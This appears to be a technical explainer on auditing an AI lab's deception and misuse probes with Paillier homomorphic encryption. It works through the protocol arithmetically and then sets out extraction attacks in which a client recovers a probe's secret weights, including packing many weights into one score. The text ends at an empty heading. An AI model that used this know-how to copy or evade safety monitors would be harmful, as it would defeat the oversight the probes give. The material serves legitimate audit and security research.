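# Auditing a lab's linear probes on private data with additively homomorphic encryption

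## Probes, auditors and the problem of two secrets

A linear probe is a small classifier that an AI company runs on the internal numbers of its language model to detect things like misuse or deception. Additively homomorphic encryption lets one party do simple arithmetic on another party's numbers without seeing them. Together they suggest a way to audit a probe. An outside party encrypts its private data, the company scores the encrypted data with its secret probe, and only the outside party can decrypt the result. Researchers have tested the parts of this proposal separately, but as of December 2026 nobody has published a trial of exactly this arrangement.

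### From activation to flag

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation, whose length d is typically several thousand. Nobody chooses what the individual numbers mean, but the vector as a whole contains much information about the text, some of which is easy to extract.

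A linear probe does the reading with a weight vector w, as long as the activation, and a single extra number b, the bias. It multiplies each entry of the activation x by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds the bias:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

In a toy model with d = 3, if x = (2, −1, 3), w = (1, 4, 2) and b = 1, the score is 2 − 4 + 6 + 1 = 5. A real probe has several thousand terms in the sum and is otherwise the same.

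Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they studied image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers. They trained each probe separately and never let it influence the model. Probes for monitoring are kept separate in the same way, so a lab (the party that holds the probe weights and runs the model) can retrain or replace a probe without changing the model, which makes the lab harder to audit.

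The weights come from labelled examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trains its probes. The researchers collect texts labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the language model and save the activations from one layer near the middle. They then fit the probe, which for a linear probe amounts to logistic regression. This method converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities are close to the labels.

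Much of the work of building a probe is preparing the examples. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write texts to train a probe that detects conversations in which something serious could go wrong. One high-stakes example is an outburst about negligence at a construction site, and a low-stakes one is an equally dramatic plea to settle where to have dinner. The first attempts relied too much on giveaway words, so the researchers filtered out texts that a crude word-counting classifier could sort. For deception, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts, labelled for whether the model says something it has reason to believe is false.

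A conversation has many tokens and therefore many activations. Some probes use only one token near the end. Kramár and colleagues use a plain linear probe as a baseline. It averages the scores of all tokens, which gives the same result as scoring the average activation, so it is still one weighted sum.

The lab raises a flag when the score is above a threshold. A flag may trigger a refusal, or a second check by a slower classifier that needs more compute. The lab can skip the sigmoid in this step because the sigmoid never changes the order of two scores, so a cut-off of 0.5 on the probability is the same as a cut-off of 0 on the score. This matters because additively homomorphic encryption can compute a weighted sum but not a sigmoid.

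### Counting a probe's errors

Suppose a lab tries its probe on nine conversations. Four are targets, meaning that they contain what the probe should detect, and they score 9, 7, 5 and 3. Five are harmless and score 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0. Recall is the share of targets that the probe flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Both depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Targets flagged | Recall | Harmless flagged | False-positive rate |
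|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 4.5 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 6.5 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |

No threshold classifies every item correctly, because the scores of the two groups overlap. Labs often choose a threshold that keeps false alarms to a tolerable rate, such as 1% of harmless items, and accept the resulting recall.

AUROC is the chance that a random target scores above a random harmless item, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, as *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* (Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki, 2024) explains for medical tests. The nine conversations make 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of a target and a harmless item, and the target scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. A high AUROC can still mislead. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe with an AUROC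 of 0.979 caught only 18.9% of the runs it should have caught at a 1% false-positive rate. An auditor therefore wants the error rates at the threshold the lab uses.

The choice of harmless examples matters just as much. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki use the example of a test for Alzheimer's disease, which should be evaluated on people with memory problems, some of whom have the disease. Measuring its false alarms on healthy people instead would badly bias the estimate. The same problem arises with probes, because a pharmacist who asks about lethal doses, or a lawyer who reconstructs a client's fraud, writes text that is much closer to real misuse than small talk is. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test case partly because harmful requests there look so much like ordinary defensive work, and they found that probes perform poorly on inputs unlike their training data. *One Probe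 Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear deception probes raise false alarms on honest answers even in simple situations.

So a probe's false-positive rate on the lab's own test set is weak evidence of its rate at a hospital or a law firm. To measure that rate, somebody has to run the probe on the kind of conversations people have there. Public datasets help a little (McKenzie and colleagues tested on medical transcripts), but the conversations that would give a definite answer are private.

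### Why neither side will show its material

Demand for outside checks is growing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for independent auditors with deep access to non-public information to verify the safety claims of the leading AI companies. Illinois now requires yearly independent audits of the developers of the most capable models, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have made a voluntary pledge to the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. How much access these auditors will get is unsettled. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an offer by Anthropic's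 chief executive to give outside evaluators about as much access as the company's own risk teams have, provided the company can redact proprietary information from what the evaluators publish.

An audit of a probe needs to measure only how often the probe errs on real conversations of a given kind. The client, who may be a user or an auditor acting for users, holds these conversations.

The client will not hand over its files. A doctor or lawyer owes confidentiality to the people in them, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that data-protection law such as the EU's GDPR can obstruct even a private transfer. A safety check can itself leak private data. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant that is about to email a price quotation.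 An outside service that checks whether the email is safe to send would see internal costs and customer names, even if it then blocked the email. Sending vectors instead of text does not solve this, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct the text from an embedding (a vector that summarises a passage) or from an activation. An auditor also has reason to keep its test items secret from the lab, which could otherwise train on them and make the next audit worthless.

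The lab will not hand over the weights either, because they are proprietary, the product of training data and engineering that a competitor would like to have. People who know exactly how a safeguard works can also evade it more easily.

Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something the other wants to keep private. Current practice mostly protects the lab. Evaluators usually send their tests through an interface the lab runs and have to trust the lab's word that it keeps no copy. Some evaluators do not trust that assurance. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, for example, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept their fully private set off the company's servers.

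A probe audit is an easier case than most because neither side needs the other's secret (the lab's w or the auditor's x). The auditor needs only w·x + b, a single number for each conversation, which it can compare with the threshold and with its own label.

### Arithmetic on hidden numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets people compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, which ordinary encryption does not. E(a) denotes the encryption of a number a. Under an additively homomorphic scheme, anyone who holds E(a) and E(c) can compute E(a + c), and anyone who holds E(a) and knows a number k can compute E(k·a). Neither step needs the decryption key or reveals a or c. Paillier encryption, published in 1999, is the best-known scheme of this kind.

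Such a scheme cannot compute E(a·c), the encrypted product of two hidden numbers, from E(a) and E(c). It also doesn't let anyone without the key tell which of two hidden numbers is larger. This second limit is partly for safety, since a lab that could check whether a hidden number exceeds 100, then 50, then 75 would soon know the number. A comparison whose answer stays encrypted would be safe, but it requires more than addition. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer scheme called CKKS, which can multiply hidden numbers, but still has to approximate the comparison with a chain of polynomials of degrees 15, 27 and 29. A purely additive scheme cannot evaluate these polynomials because raising a hidden number to a power requires multiplying hidden numbers.

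A linear score needs neither of the missing operations. The lab can't see the activation, but it knows its own weights, so each product in the sum multiplies an encrypted number by a known one. In the toy example, the client sends E(2), E(−1) and E(3). The lab multiplies by its weights 1, 4 and 2 to get E(2), E(−4) and E(6), then adds these together with the bias and returns E(5), which the client decrypts to 5. The lab sees only ciphertexts and never sends its weights to the client.

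*LLM-Redactor* (2026) puts the slowdown from running a full language model under homomorphic encryption at 10,000 to 100,000 times. The practical version encrypts only the last step, so somebody must first compute x without encryption.

SealCall, built by Luo and colleagues, is the closest published system to such an audit. Software on the user's side turns an AI agent's planned action into a vector and encrypts it, an outside service compares it with encrypted examples of unsafe actions, and the user's side decrypts the results and applies a threshold. With vectors of length 256 and 16 examples, each check takes 0.176 seconds on average. The design would also accept a linear classifier. But SealCall checks the user's agent and does not measure error rates, and it is mainly meant to protect the user's privacy. Luo and colleagues treat protecting the provider's material from whoever decrypts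 the results as a separate problem, and a lab with a secret probe would want that protection.

### What could still go wrong

Cryptographers distinguish between semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see, and malicious parties, which may send any message, including malformed ones. A semi-honest lab scores every vector correctly and then studies the ciphertexts, but it learns nothing from them if the encryption is sound. A malicious lab could score with other weights. A semi-honest client sends real activations and keeps the scores, while a malicious client sends vectors invented to expose w. Encryption makes a malicious client harder to police because the lab cannot see the vectors it is scoring.

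Whether the exchange would work as an audit comes down to four questions:

1. What does the score give away? The lab computes it from the weights, so a client who collects enough scores may be able to work back to them. Returning only the flag would reveal less, but it requires the comparison that additive encryption lacks.
2. Where does the client's activation come from? The probe fits the activations of the lab's own model, which the client does not have. If the client has to submit the conversation to that model to get x, the lab has seen the conversation and the encryption protects nothing.
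3. Is the audited probe the deployed one? A lab could answer the auditor with a well-behaved probe and run a different one on its customers. Bucknall and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software recognised the official test and weakened the emission controls outside it.
4. Do other means do better? The main rival is a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated region of a processor that encrypts its memory and can prove which software it runs. Both sides could load their secrets into one, provided they trust the hardware.

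## Scoring an encrypted vector: the Paillier protocol of Joye and Petitcolas

These four questions arise only if the exchange itself works. It does for a linear score, and a small case can be checked by hand. In *PINFER*, Joye and Petitcolas (2019) published a protocol that takes one message in each direction. They had in mind machine learning sold as a service, where a company owns a trained model, say for medical diagnosis, and a customer wants a prediction without showing the data. A lab with a secret probe and a client with a secret activation are in the same position.

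Joye and Petitcolas set three requirements, in decreasing order of importance: the server must learn nothing about the input, the server must learn nothing about the result, and the client must learn nothing about the model beyond what the results reveal. The protocol meets all three if both sides are semi-honest.

### Paillier encryption

To make the keys, the client picks two large primes p and q at random and multiplies them to get N = pq. It sends N to the lab as the public key and keeps p and q as the private key. In practice N has 2048 bits or more, which is over 600 decimal digits. The example in this section uses p = 5, q = 7 and N = 35 to keep the numbers small, but keys this small provide no security.

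Messages are whole numbers from 0 to N − 1. Ciphertexts are numbers modulo N², so after each calculation only the remainder on division by N² counts. For N = 35 that means division by 1225. To encrypt a message m, the client picks a fresh random number r between 1 and N − 1, with no factor in common with N, and computes

E(m) = (1 + mN) · r^N mod N²

Suppose the activation has only two coordinates, x = (3, 2), and the client picks r = 2 for the first and r = 3 for the second:

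E(3) = 106 · 2^35 mod 1225 = 106 · 18 mod 1225 = 683

E(2) = 71 · 3^35 mod 1225 = 71 · 607 mod 1225 = 222

The factor 1 + mN contains the message, and r^N masks it. Because r is random, the same message encrypts differently each time. With r = 3 instead of 2, the message 3 would have become 642. Without this randomness, the lab could encrypt guesses with the public key and look for a match.

To decrypt a ciphertext c, the client first recovers r. The factor 1 + mN leaves a remainder of 1 on division by N, so modulo N the message drops out and c is simply r^N. Taking an N-th root modulo N is easy for someone who knows p and q:

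r = c^u mod N, where u is the inverse of N modulo (p − 1)(q − 1)

The client then divides c by r^N modulo N², which leaves 1 + mN. It subtracts 1, divides by N and has m.

Two rules make the scheme additively homomorphic. Multiplying two ciphertexts adds their messages, and raising a ciphertext to the power k multiplies its message by k:

E(m₁) · E(m₂) mod N² = E(m₁ + m₂)

E(m)^k mod N² = E(k·m)

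The first rule follows from multiplying out the message factors. (1 + m₁N)(1 + m₂N) equals 1 + (m₁ + m₂)N + m₁m₂N², and the last term disappears because it is a multiple of N². The two masks combine into (r₁r₂)^N, which is a mask of the same form. The second rule is the first one applied k times. In *Private Text Classification* (2018), Hanlen, Nock and colleagues proposed using Paillier encryption on confidential text such as health records, and they point out that k must be unencrypted, as the lab's weights are.

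### The exchange, step by step

The core protocol of Joye and Petitcolas goes as follows when the model is a probe:

1. The client encrypts each coordinate of x separately and sends the d ciphertexts to the lab, together with N.
2. The lab raises each ciphertext to the power of the matching weight and multiplies the results together. This gives an encryption of w·x.
3. The lab encrypts its bias b under the client's public key, with a random number of its own, and multiplies that in too. It returns the product, a single ciphertext.
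4. The client decrypts the reply, gets w·x + b and compares it with the threshold on its own machine.

In one line, the reply is

E(b) · E(x₁)^w₁ · E(x₂)^w₂ · … · E(x_d)^w_d mod N²

In the small example, the lab's weights are w = (2, 5), with no bias. The lab computes 683² mod 1225 = 989 and 222⁵ mod 1225 = 1032, then multiplies the results to get 989 × 1032 mod 1225 = 223.

The client decrypts 223. Here (p − 1)(q − 1) is 24, and the inverse of 35 modulo 24 is 11, since 35 × 11 = 385 is one more than a multiple of 24. So r = 223^11 mod 35 = 27. The mask is 27^35 mod 1225 = 293, and dividing 223 by 293 modulo 1225 gives 561. Then (561 − 1)/35 = 16, which is correct because 2·3 + 5·2 = 16. The lab has handled only 683, 222 and 223, and it cannot turn these back into 3, 2 and 16 without the factors of N.

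### Why the lab must re-randomise its reply

The reply 223 is correct, but it isn't safe to send. While decrypting it to 16, the client also recovered r = 27, which depends on the weights. When the lab raised the ciphertexts to powers, it raised the client's random numbers, 2 and 3, to the same powers, so r = 2^w₁ · 3^w₂ mod 35. Because the client knows 2 and 3, this gives it a second equation in w.

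In the example this gives everything away. If the client knows that the weights are whole numbers and not negative, a score of 16 leaves three possibilities, and only one of them fits the second equation:

| Possible weights | Score 3w₁ + 2w₂ | 2^w₁ · 3^w₂ mod 35 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 8) | 16 | 16 |
| (2, 5) | 16 | 27 |
| (4, 2) | 16 | 4 |

A client could not list every possible set of thousands of weights, but it could still confirm a guess, such as that the lab is using weights that leaked last year. A malicious client could choose p, q and its random numbers so that one reply revealed dozens of weights.

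Preventing this leak takes little computation. The lab picks a random number s and multiplies its reply by s^N mod N², which is an encryption of 0. With s = 4 the multiplier is 324 and the reply becomes 223 · 324 mod 1225 = 1202. This still decrypts to 16, but the random number that the client recovers is now 27 · 4 mod 35 = 3. Each of the three candidates in the table is consistent with 3 for some value of s, so the client can't use the second equation to rule any of them out, and a semi-honest client learns only the score.

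Joye and Petitcolas get the same effect without a separate step, because the lab encrypts the bias with fresh randomness in step 3, which randomizes the whole product. A programmer could easily remove this protection by accident, since multiplying by the bare factor 1 + bN also adds the bias and is much faster. The scores would still be correct, so ordinary testing would not reveal the mistake.

### Why a raw score gives away no more than a probability

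Additively homomorphic encryption cannot compute the sigmoid that turns a score into a probability, and earlier designs tried to approximate it. One used a degree-7 polynomial that was accurate to about two digits. It required fully homomorphic encryption, which can also multiply encrypted numbers but needs much more computation.

Joye and Petitcolas avoid the problem by leaving the sigmoid to the client, which can compute it exactly. The client then sees the raw score, but this reveals no more than the probability would. The sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so a client that received the probability y could recover the score as ln(y/(1 − y)). A probability of 0.881, for example, can only have come from a score of about 2. The same argument applies to every function that never repeats a value, including several that neural networks use, such as tanh.

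The argument holds only if the lab would otherwise have returned the probability at full precision. A lab that rounds to two decimals reveals less, because scores of 6 and 9 both give a probability of 1.00. Under additive encryption the lab cannot round, because rounding is not a weighted sum. Joye and Petitcolas suggest adding random noise to the score before returning it to limit what the results reveal about the model, but the noise would also make the audit less precise.

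### Fractions, negative numbers and overflow

Paillier encryption works on whole numbers from 0 to N − 1, but activations and weights are fractions and often negative. The usual way to handle fractions is fixed-point encoding, which keeps P binary digits of the fractional part by multiplying each number by 2^P and dropping whatever remains after the decimal point. With P = 4, each number is multiplied by 16, so an activation entry of 0.75 becomes 12 and a weight of 0.5 becomes 8.

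Their product is 96. Both factors were multiplied by 16, so the client divides by 16² = 256 to get the correct value, 0.375. In general, the decrypted score is too large by a factor of 2^(2P). The client divides by this factor after decryption because the lab cannot divide and round an encrypted number. The lab also has to encode its bias with the multiplier 2^(2P), or the bias would be far too small relative to the rest of the sum.

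The lab and the client agree to read the upper half of the range as negative numbers. With N = 35, the numbers 0 to 17 stand for themselves and 18 to 34 stand for −17 to −1. To apply a weight of −5, the lab inverts the ciphertext modulo N² and raises the inverse to the power 5. With weights (2, −5), the example would decrypt to 31, which the client reads as −4, the correct value of 6 − 10.

A large score can overflow. If the second weight were 6 instead of 5, the true score would be 18, but the client would read it as −17. The client would mistake a strong alarm for a strong all-clear and get no error message. To prevent this, N must be more than twice the largest possible score.

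The score fits easily within N at realistic sizes. Joye and Petitcolas keep P = 53 binary digits, the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, and scale all inputs and weights to lie between −1 and 1. The score then needs at most 111 bits with 30 features and 119 bits with 4,096 coordinates, while N has 2048 bits. Activation entries can be much larger than 1, but even an entry of a million would add only 20 bits.

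An auditor could use the spare room to score many conversations at once. The lab multiplies the first coordinate of every conversation by the same weight w₁, so the client can pack the first coordinates of many conversations into one large number, each in its own block of digits, and encrypt them together. The client does the same for each remaining coordinate, and the decrypted reply contains all the scores side by side. Setting P = 24 keeps the total rounding error below about 0.0005 if entries and weights lie between −1 and 1. A score then fits into 62 bits including its sign, and 33 conversations can share one set of ciphertexts. The lab only needs to know the layout, so that it can add its bias to each block. However, a malicious client can use the same room to pack many weights into a single score by sending huge invented coordinates.

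### Time and message size

Joye and Petitcolas wrote their protocols in Python, with a fast library for large numbers, and ran them on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-4770 processor. They tested randomly generated models and models for five public datasets, which covered spam email, hearing disorders, credit approval, breast cancer and recognizing physical activity from smartphone sensors. For each model and several key sizes, they averaged the time over 100 runs and reported it in milliseconds. The protocols spent most of their time raising large numbers to large powers, and the running time grew in proportion to the number of features.

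A probe for a language model is much larger than these. With d = 4096, a typical length, the client has to compute 4,096 masks r^N, each with a 2048-bit exponent. At 10 milliseconds per mask, a reasonable guess for one core of a desktop processor, one vector takes about 41 seconds. The masks don't depend on the data, so the client can compute them in advance, and packing 33 conversations together reduces the time to just over a second per conversation. The lab should need about a second per vector, because its exponents are the weights, which at 53 bits are about 39 times shorter than N.

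A ciphertext is a number modulo N², so it takes twice as many bits as N. With a 2048-bit N, each encrypted coordinate takes 4096 bits, or 512 bytes. Joye and Petitcolas give a total message size of about 15 kB for 30 features, including the public key. For 4,096 coordinates, the message takes 2 MiB (4,096 × 512 bytes) plus 256 bytes for the key.

| Coordinates | Size of N | Client sends | Lab returns |
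|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2048 bits | about 15 kB | 512 bytes |
| 4,096 | 2048 bits | 2 MiB | 512 bytes |
| 4,096 | 3072 bits | 3 MiB | 768 bytes |

Unencrypted, the same activation takes 8 KiB at 16 bits per entry, so encryption makes it 256 times larger. Without packing, an audit with 1,000 conversations would upload about 2 GiB, which would take a few minutes on a good connection.

### One vector per conversation

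These figures are for a single vector, but a conversation has an activation for every token. If the client had to encrypt each one, a 1,000-token conversation would take up about 2 GiB and require over 11 hours of computing on one core.

For a probe that averages its token scores, this is unnecessary. Write x₁ to x_T for the activations of the T tokens. Then

(1/T) · [(w·x₁ + b) + … + (w·x_T + b)] = w · [(x₁ + … + x_T)/T] + b

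The left side is the mean of the token scores, and the right side is the score of the mean activation. For example, if two tokens have activations (3, 2) and (1, 4), and the weights are (2, 5) as before, the token scores are 16 and 22, with a mean of 19. The mean activation is (2, 3), and its score is also 4 + 15 = 19.

So the client can average the vectors locally, in plaintext, and encrypt only the result. This also helps the lab, because the client receives one number per conversation instead of a thousand, which gives it less information for reconstructing the weights.

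This shortcut works only because the probe averages over tokens. A probe that takes the highest token score would return 22 here, and in general that maximum can't be computed from the averaged activations. The client would have to send each token's activations separately, decrypt the scores, and find the maximum itself. A probe that reads a single fixed token needs only one encrypted vector, as an averaging probe does.

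### What the security rests on

Paillier encryption keeps the client's data hidden under the assumption that, without p and q, nobody can tell numbers of the form r^N mod N² from other numbers modulo N² (the decisional composite residuosity assumption). Anyone who factors N can tell them apart and read the client's data. The assumption could also fail even if factoring stays hard.

The public factoring record was broken twice in September 2026. On 3 September, Eric Lu factored the 862-bit challenge number RSA-260, the first new record since February 2020, according to Gudipati (2026) in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, an entry in a database of notable primes. On 19 September, Weis (2026) factored the 896-bit *RSA-896* with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. He published both prime factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. Ivezic (2026) explains in *RSA-896 Factored With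 Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the computation ran on idle graphics processors and that 2048-bit numbers remain out of reach for ordinary computers.

According to *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks the records, a 2048-bit number is still about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896, and the 2026 results came from faster engineering, not new mathematics. The figure is an extrapolation from the standard formula for the running time of the number field sieve, the method behind these records, and would no longer apply if someone found a better method. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents had found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys, while keys of 2048 bits and more remained secure, so an audit should not use 1024-bit keys to save time.

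Official guidance now favours 3072 bits where this kind of key is still used. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Valsorda (2026) explains in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the agency allows RSA as a stopgap for the certificates at the root of a system, with 3072 bits as the base size and 2048 for some older equipment. Hurst (2026) notes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that the agency had already asked for at least 3072 bits, so the number is not evidence of a new attack. The guidance concerns RSA, but Paillier encryption uses the same kind of N and can be broken by the same factoring methods. Going from 2048 to 3072 bits makes N a few million times harder to factor by the standard formula, but it also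 makes each encrypted vector 50% larger and each mask roughly three times slower to compute.

The NSA issued its advice after AI companies told the government about discoveries that affect some cryptography in current use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the new post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat, but they did not name the affected methods. Valsorda infers from the NSA's wording that the problem lies in a common type of elliptic curve and that RSA might be fine for now. Hurst is less sure that the wording supports any conclusion. This uncertainty is especially awkward for a probe audit, because the client may want to hide its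 data from one of the two companies that hold the unpublished findings.

Quantum computers are the longer-term problem, because a large enough one could use Shor's algorithm to quickly factor any N of practical size. *Is RSA broken?* gives 21 as the largest number factored this way on real hardware, and cites a 2025 estimate by Gidney that fewer than a million imperfect qubits would be enough for a 2048-bit key. It also reports that the US standards institute NIST plans to deprecate RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035.

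An attacker can collect ciphertexts before such a machine exists, and the NSA warns that adversaries already store encrypted material to decrypt later. A lab, or someone who breaks into its systems, could keep the client's encrypted vectors in the same way, and the client would have only the lab's promise to delete them. Sending the vectors over a post-quantum connection keeps out eavesdroppers but not the lab. Using a new N for each batch takes the client little extra work and limits how much a single factorisation exposes, but a quantum computer could factor each N in turn. Paillier encryption is therefore a poor choice for conversations that must stay confidential for decades, such as those in psychiatric records, and an additive scheme built on lattices would be safer.

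The lab re-randomises its reply so that a semi-honest client can extract only the score, not the weights. This protection does not depend on factoring being hard. The client generated N and already knows p and q, so factoring N with a quantum computer would give it no new information.

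## What scores reveal about the weights: the extraction attacks of 2016

Once the lab re-randomises its reply, a semi-honest client learns only the score from it. But each score gives the client an equation in the lab's weights, and with enough equations the client can solve for the weights, an attack called extraction. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed that extracting a linear model takes few queries. Encrypting the queries does not prevent extraction.

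### Solving for the weights

Suppose a probe has three weights and no bias, and the client receives the scores 5, 2 and 1 for the activations (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). That gives three equations:

w₁ + w₃ = 5

w₂ + w₃ = 2

w₁ + w₂ = 1

Adding the three equations gives 2(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) = 8, so the weights sum to 4. Subtracting each equation from this sum leaves w₂ = −1, w₁ = 2 and w₃ = 3. With these weights, the client can score any activation without the lab.

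A bias adds a fourth unknown, so the client needs a fourth score. The all-zero vector is a convenient input because its score is b. In general, a probe with d weights and a bias has d + 1 unknowns. The client needs at least d + 1 scores to find them, and d + 1 are enough if the client couldn't have worked out any of them from the others. Scores from random inputs almost always meet this condition.

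For d = 4096, the client needs 4,097 scores. It uploads about 8 GiB at one vector per message, and a laptop can then solve the equations in seconds. Returning probabilities instead of scores would not prevent this, because the client can undo the sigmoid. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends this to classifiers with several outputs, where the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities gives the difference between two scores.

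Tramèr and colleagues first tried the method on logistic regressions they had trained on synthetic and public datasets with up to 112 features. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Every copy gave the same label as the original on all tested inputs, and the probabilities differed on average by less than one part in a billion.

They then attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's machine-learning service, which sold predictions from logistic regressions but did not let customers download the models. One model sorted handwritten digits into ten classes using 64 features, so it had 10 × 65 = 650 weights and biases. Extracting it took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost 7 cents. Extracting another, which predicted income from the public Adult dataset, took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds, and cost 15 cents. It needed more queries because Amazon cut each numeric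 feature into ranges and learned a separate weight for each, so the researchers first had to find where the ranges began and ended by looking for jumps in the output. Both copies matched the originals on every tested input.

Amazon's service also treated missing features as zeros, so the researchers could send a single feature and get an equation with one unknown. A client in a probe audit can do the same by encrypting a vector with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere.

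### The same algebra on language models

Equation solving is still a standard attack on linear models, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), and it has also worked on commercial language models. The last layer of such a model is a large matrix that turns the final activation, of length h, into one number for each token in the vocabulary. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) sent many random prompts and collected these lists of numbers. After about h prompts, every new list is a linear combination of earlier ones, so an attacker can find h by checking when this starts. The attacker can also recover the matrix from the lists, but only up to an unknown h × h transformation, because the activations are hidden.

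"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) reports extracting the whole last layer of OpenAI's models ada and babbage for less than $20. This revealed activation lengths of 1024 and 2048, respectively, which OpenAI confirmed. The paper estimates that extracting the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Extraction is easier for a client in a probe audit because the client knows its own activations, so no unknown transformation remains.

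*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (2021) studied a public language model followed by a single private classification layer, which is even closer to the case of a secret probe on an open model. The attacker has to know the vectors that go into the private layer but doesn't need to choose them, because n random vectors of length n are usually enough. When the public part stays fixed, a small number of ordinary queries therefore gives a faithful copy of the private layer, and the attack looks just like legitimate use. A semi-honest client could run an audit with 5,000 real conversations, follow every rule, and later solve for the probe's weights from its records.

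*Gecko* (2026) proposes private inference with a public encoder and a private one-layer head. At 6,400 queries, attackers who froze the exact encoder and trained a copy of the head had a success rate of 55.81%, against 85.71% for attackers who fine-tuned a complete copy. The lower figure is little reassurance to a lab that returns scores, because these attackers trained their copies by imitation, whereas a client with precise scores can solve for the weights directly.

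### Why encryption does not help

The audit requires the client to decrypt the score, which gives it the same equation it would have had without encryption. Joye and Petitcolas call this leak unavoidable and do not count it as an attack on their protocol. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) argues that secure inference, the field that runs models on encrypted inputs, relies on the false assumption that outputs do not reveal the weights.

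SealCall has the same weakness. Luo and colleagues note that whoever decrypts its results could recover the provider's reference vectors by querying it with vectors that are zero in all but one position. They suggest a protocol with restricted outputs for providers that need protection against this.

Encryption can also make extraction easier, because the lab cannot check for strange inputs such as a vector with a single non-zero entry. *Muse* describes an attack on many protocols that assume a semi-honest client. A malicious client learned the weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best ordinary extraction attack. *SEEK* (2022) exploits a similar weakness by having the client secretly shift the values that pass between a neural network's layers and watch how the output changes. A linear probe has no such intermediate values, but it accepts inputs of any size, which a malicious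 client can exploit even more efficiently.

### Reading many weights from one score

If nobody checks the range of the inputs, the client can get all three weights of the toy probe from a single query. It encrypts (1, 100, 10000) and receives

2 · 1 − 1 · 100 + 3 · 10000 = 29902

The client reads this number two digits at a time from the right. The last two digits, 02, give w₁ = 2. That leaves 299, which is 3 · 100 − 1, so w₂ = −1 and w₃ = 3. The large multipliers put each weight into its own block of digits, and this works for any whole-number weights between −50 and 49.

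For 16-bit weights, the client sends the inputs 1, 2^16, 2^32 and so on, which puts each weight in its own block of 16 binary digits. A score that contains k weights can take 2^(16k) different values. A Paillier message can take N values, and a 2048-bit N lies between 2^2047 and 2^2048, so k can be at most 127. At 127 weights per query, the client can recover a probe with d = 4096 in 33 queries, since 4096/127 is about 32.3. The 33 queries have room for 4,191 weights, so the client can leave a few blocks free for the bias in the first query and subtract it from the later replies.

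An audit of 33 conversations would therefore be enough to copy the whole probe. A longer key protects the client's data better but also lets the client copy the probe with fewer queries. With a 3072-bit N, each query reveals 191 weights, so 22 queries are enough.

The lab could require a cryptographic proof that every input lies in the normal range. It could also limit what a reply reveals, which needs no help from the client. If weights and activations both have 16 bits, a score with 4,096 terms computed from inputs in the normal range fits into about 44 bits, including its sign and some room for the bias. The lab shifts the score so that it cannot be negative, picks a random whole number R from 0 up to about N/2^44, and adds R · 2^44 to the encrypted score. The client keeps only the lowest 44 bits, which still contain the score if the inputs were in range, and R randomizes the higher bits.

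For any given score, R spreads the reply evenly over about N/2^44 of the N possible values. If the client's N is well formed, each reply can therefore reveal at most log₂ N − log₂(N/2^44) = 44 bits of information about the weights. The vector w has 4096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, so a malicious client would need at least 1,490 replies to recover it, instead of 33. But an honest client can no longer pack many conversations into one reply.

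### What too few scores reveal

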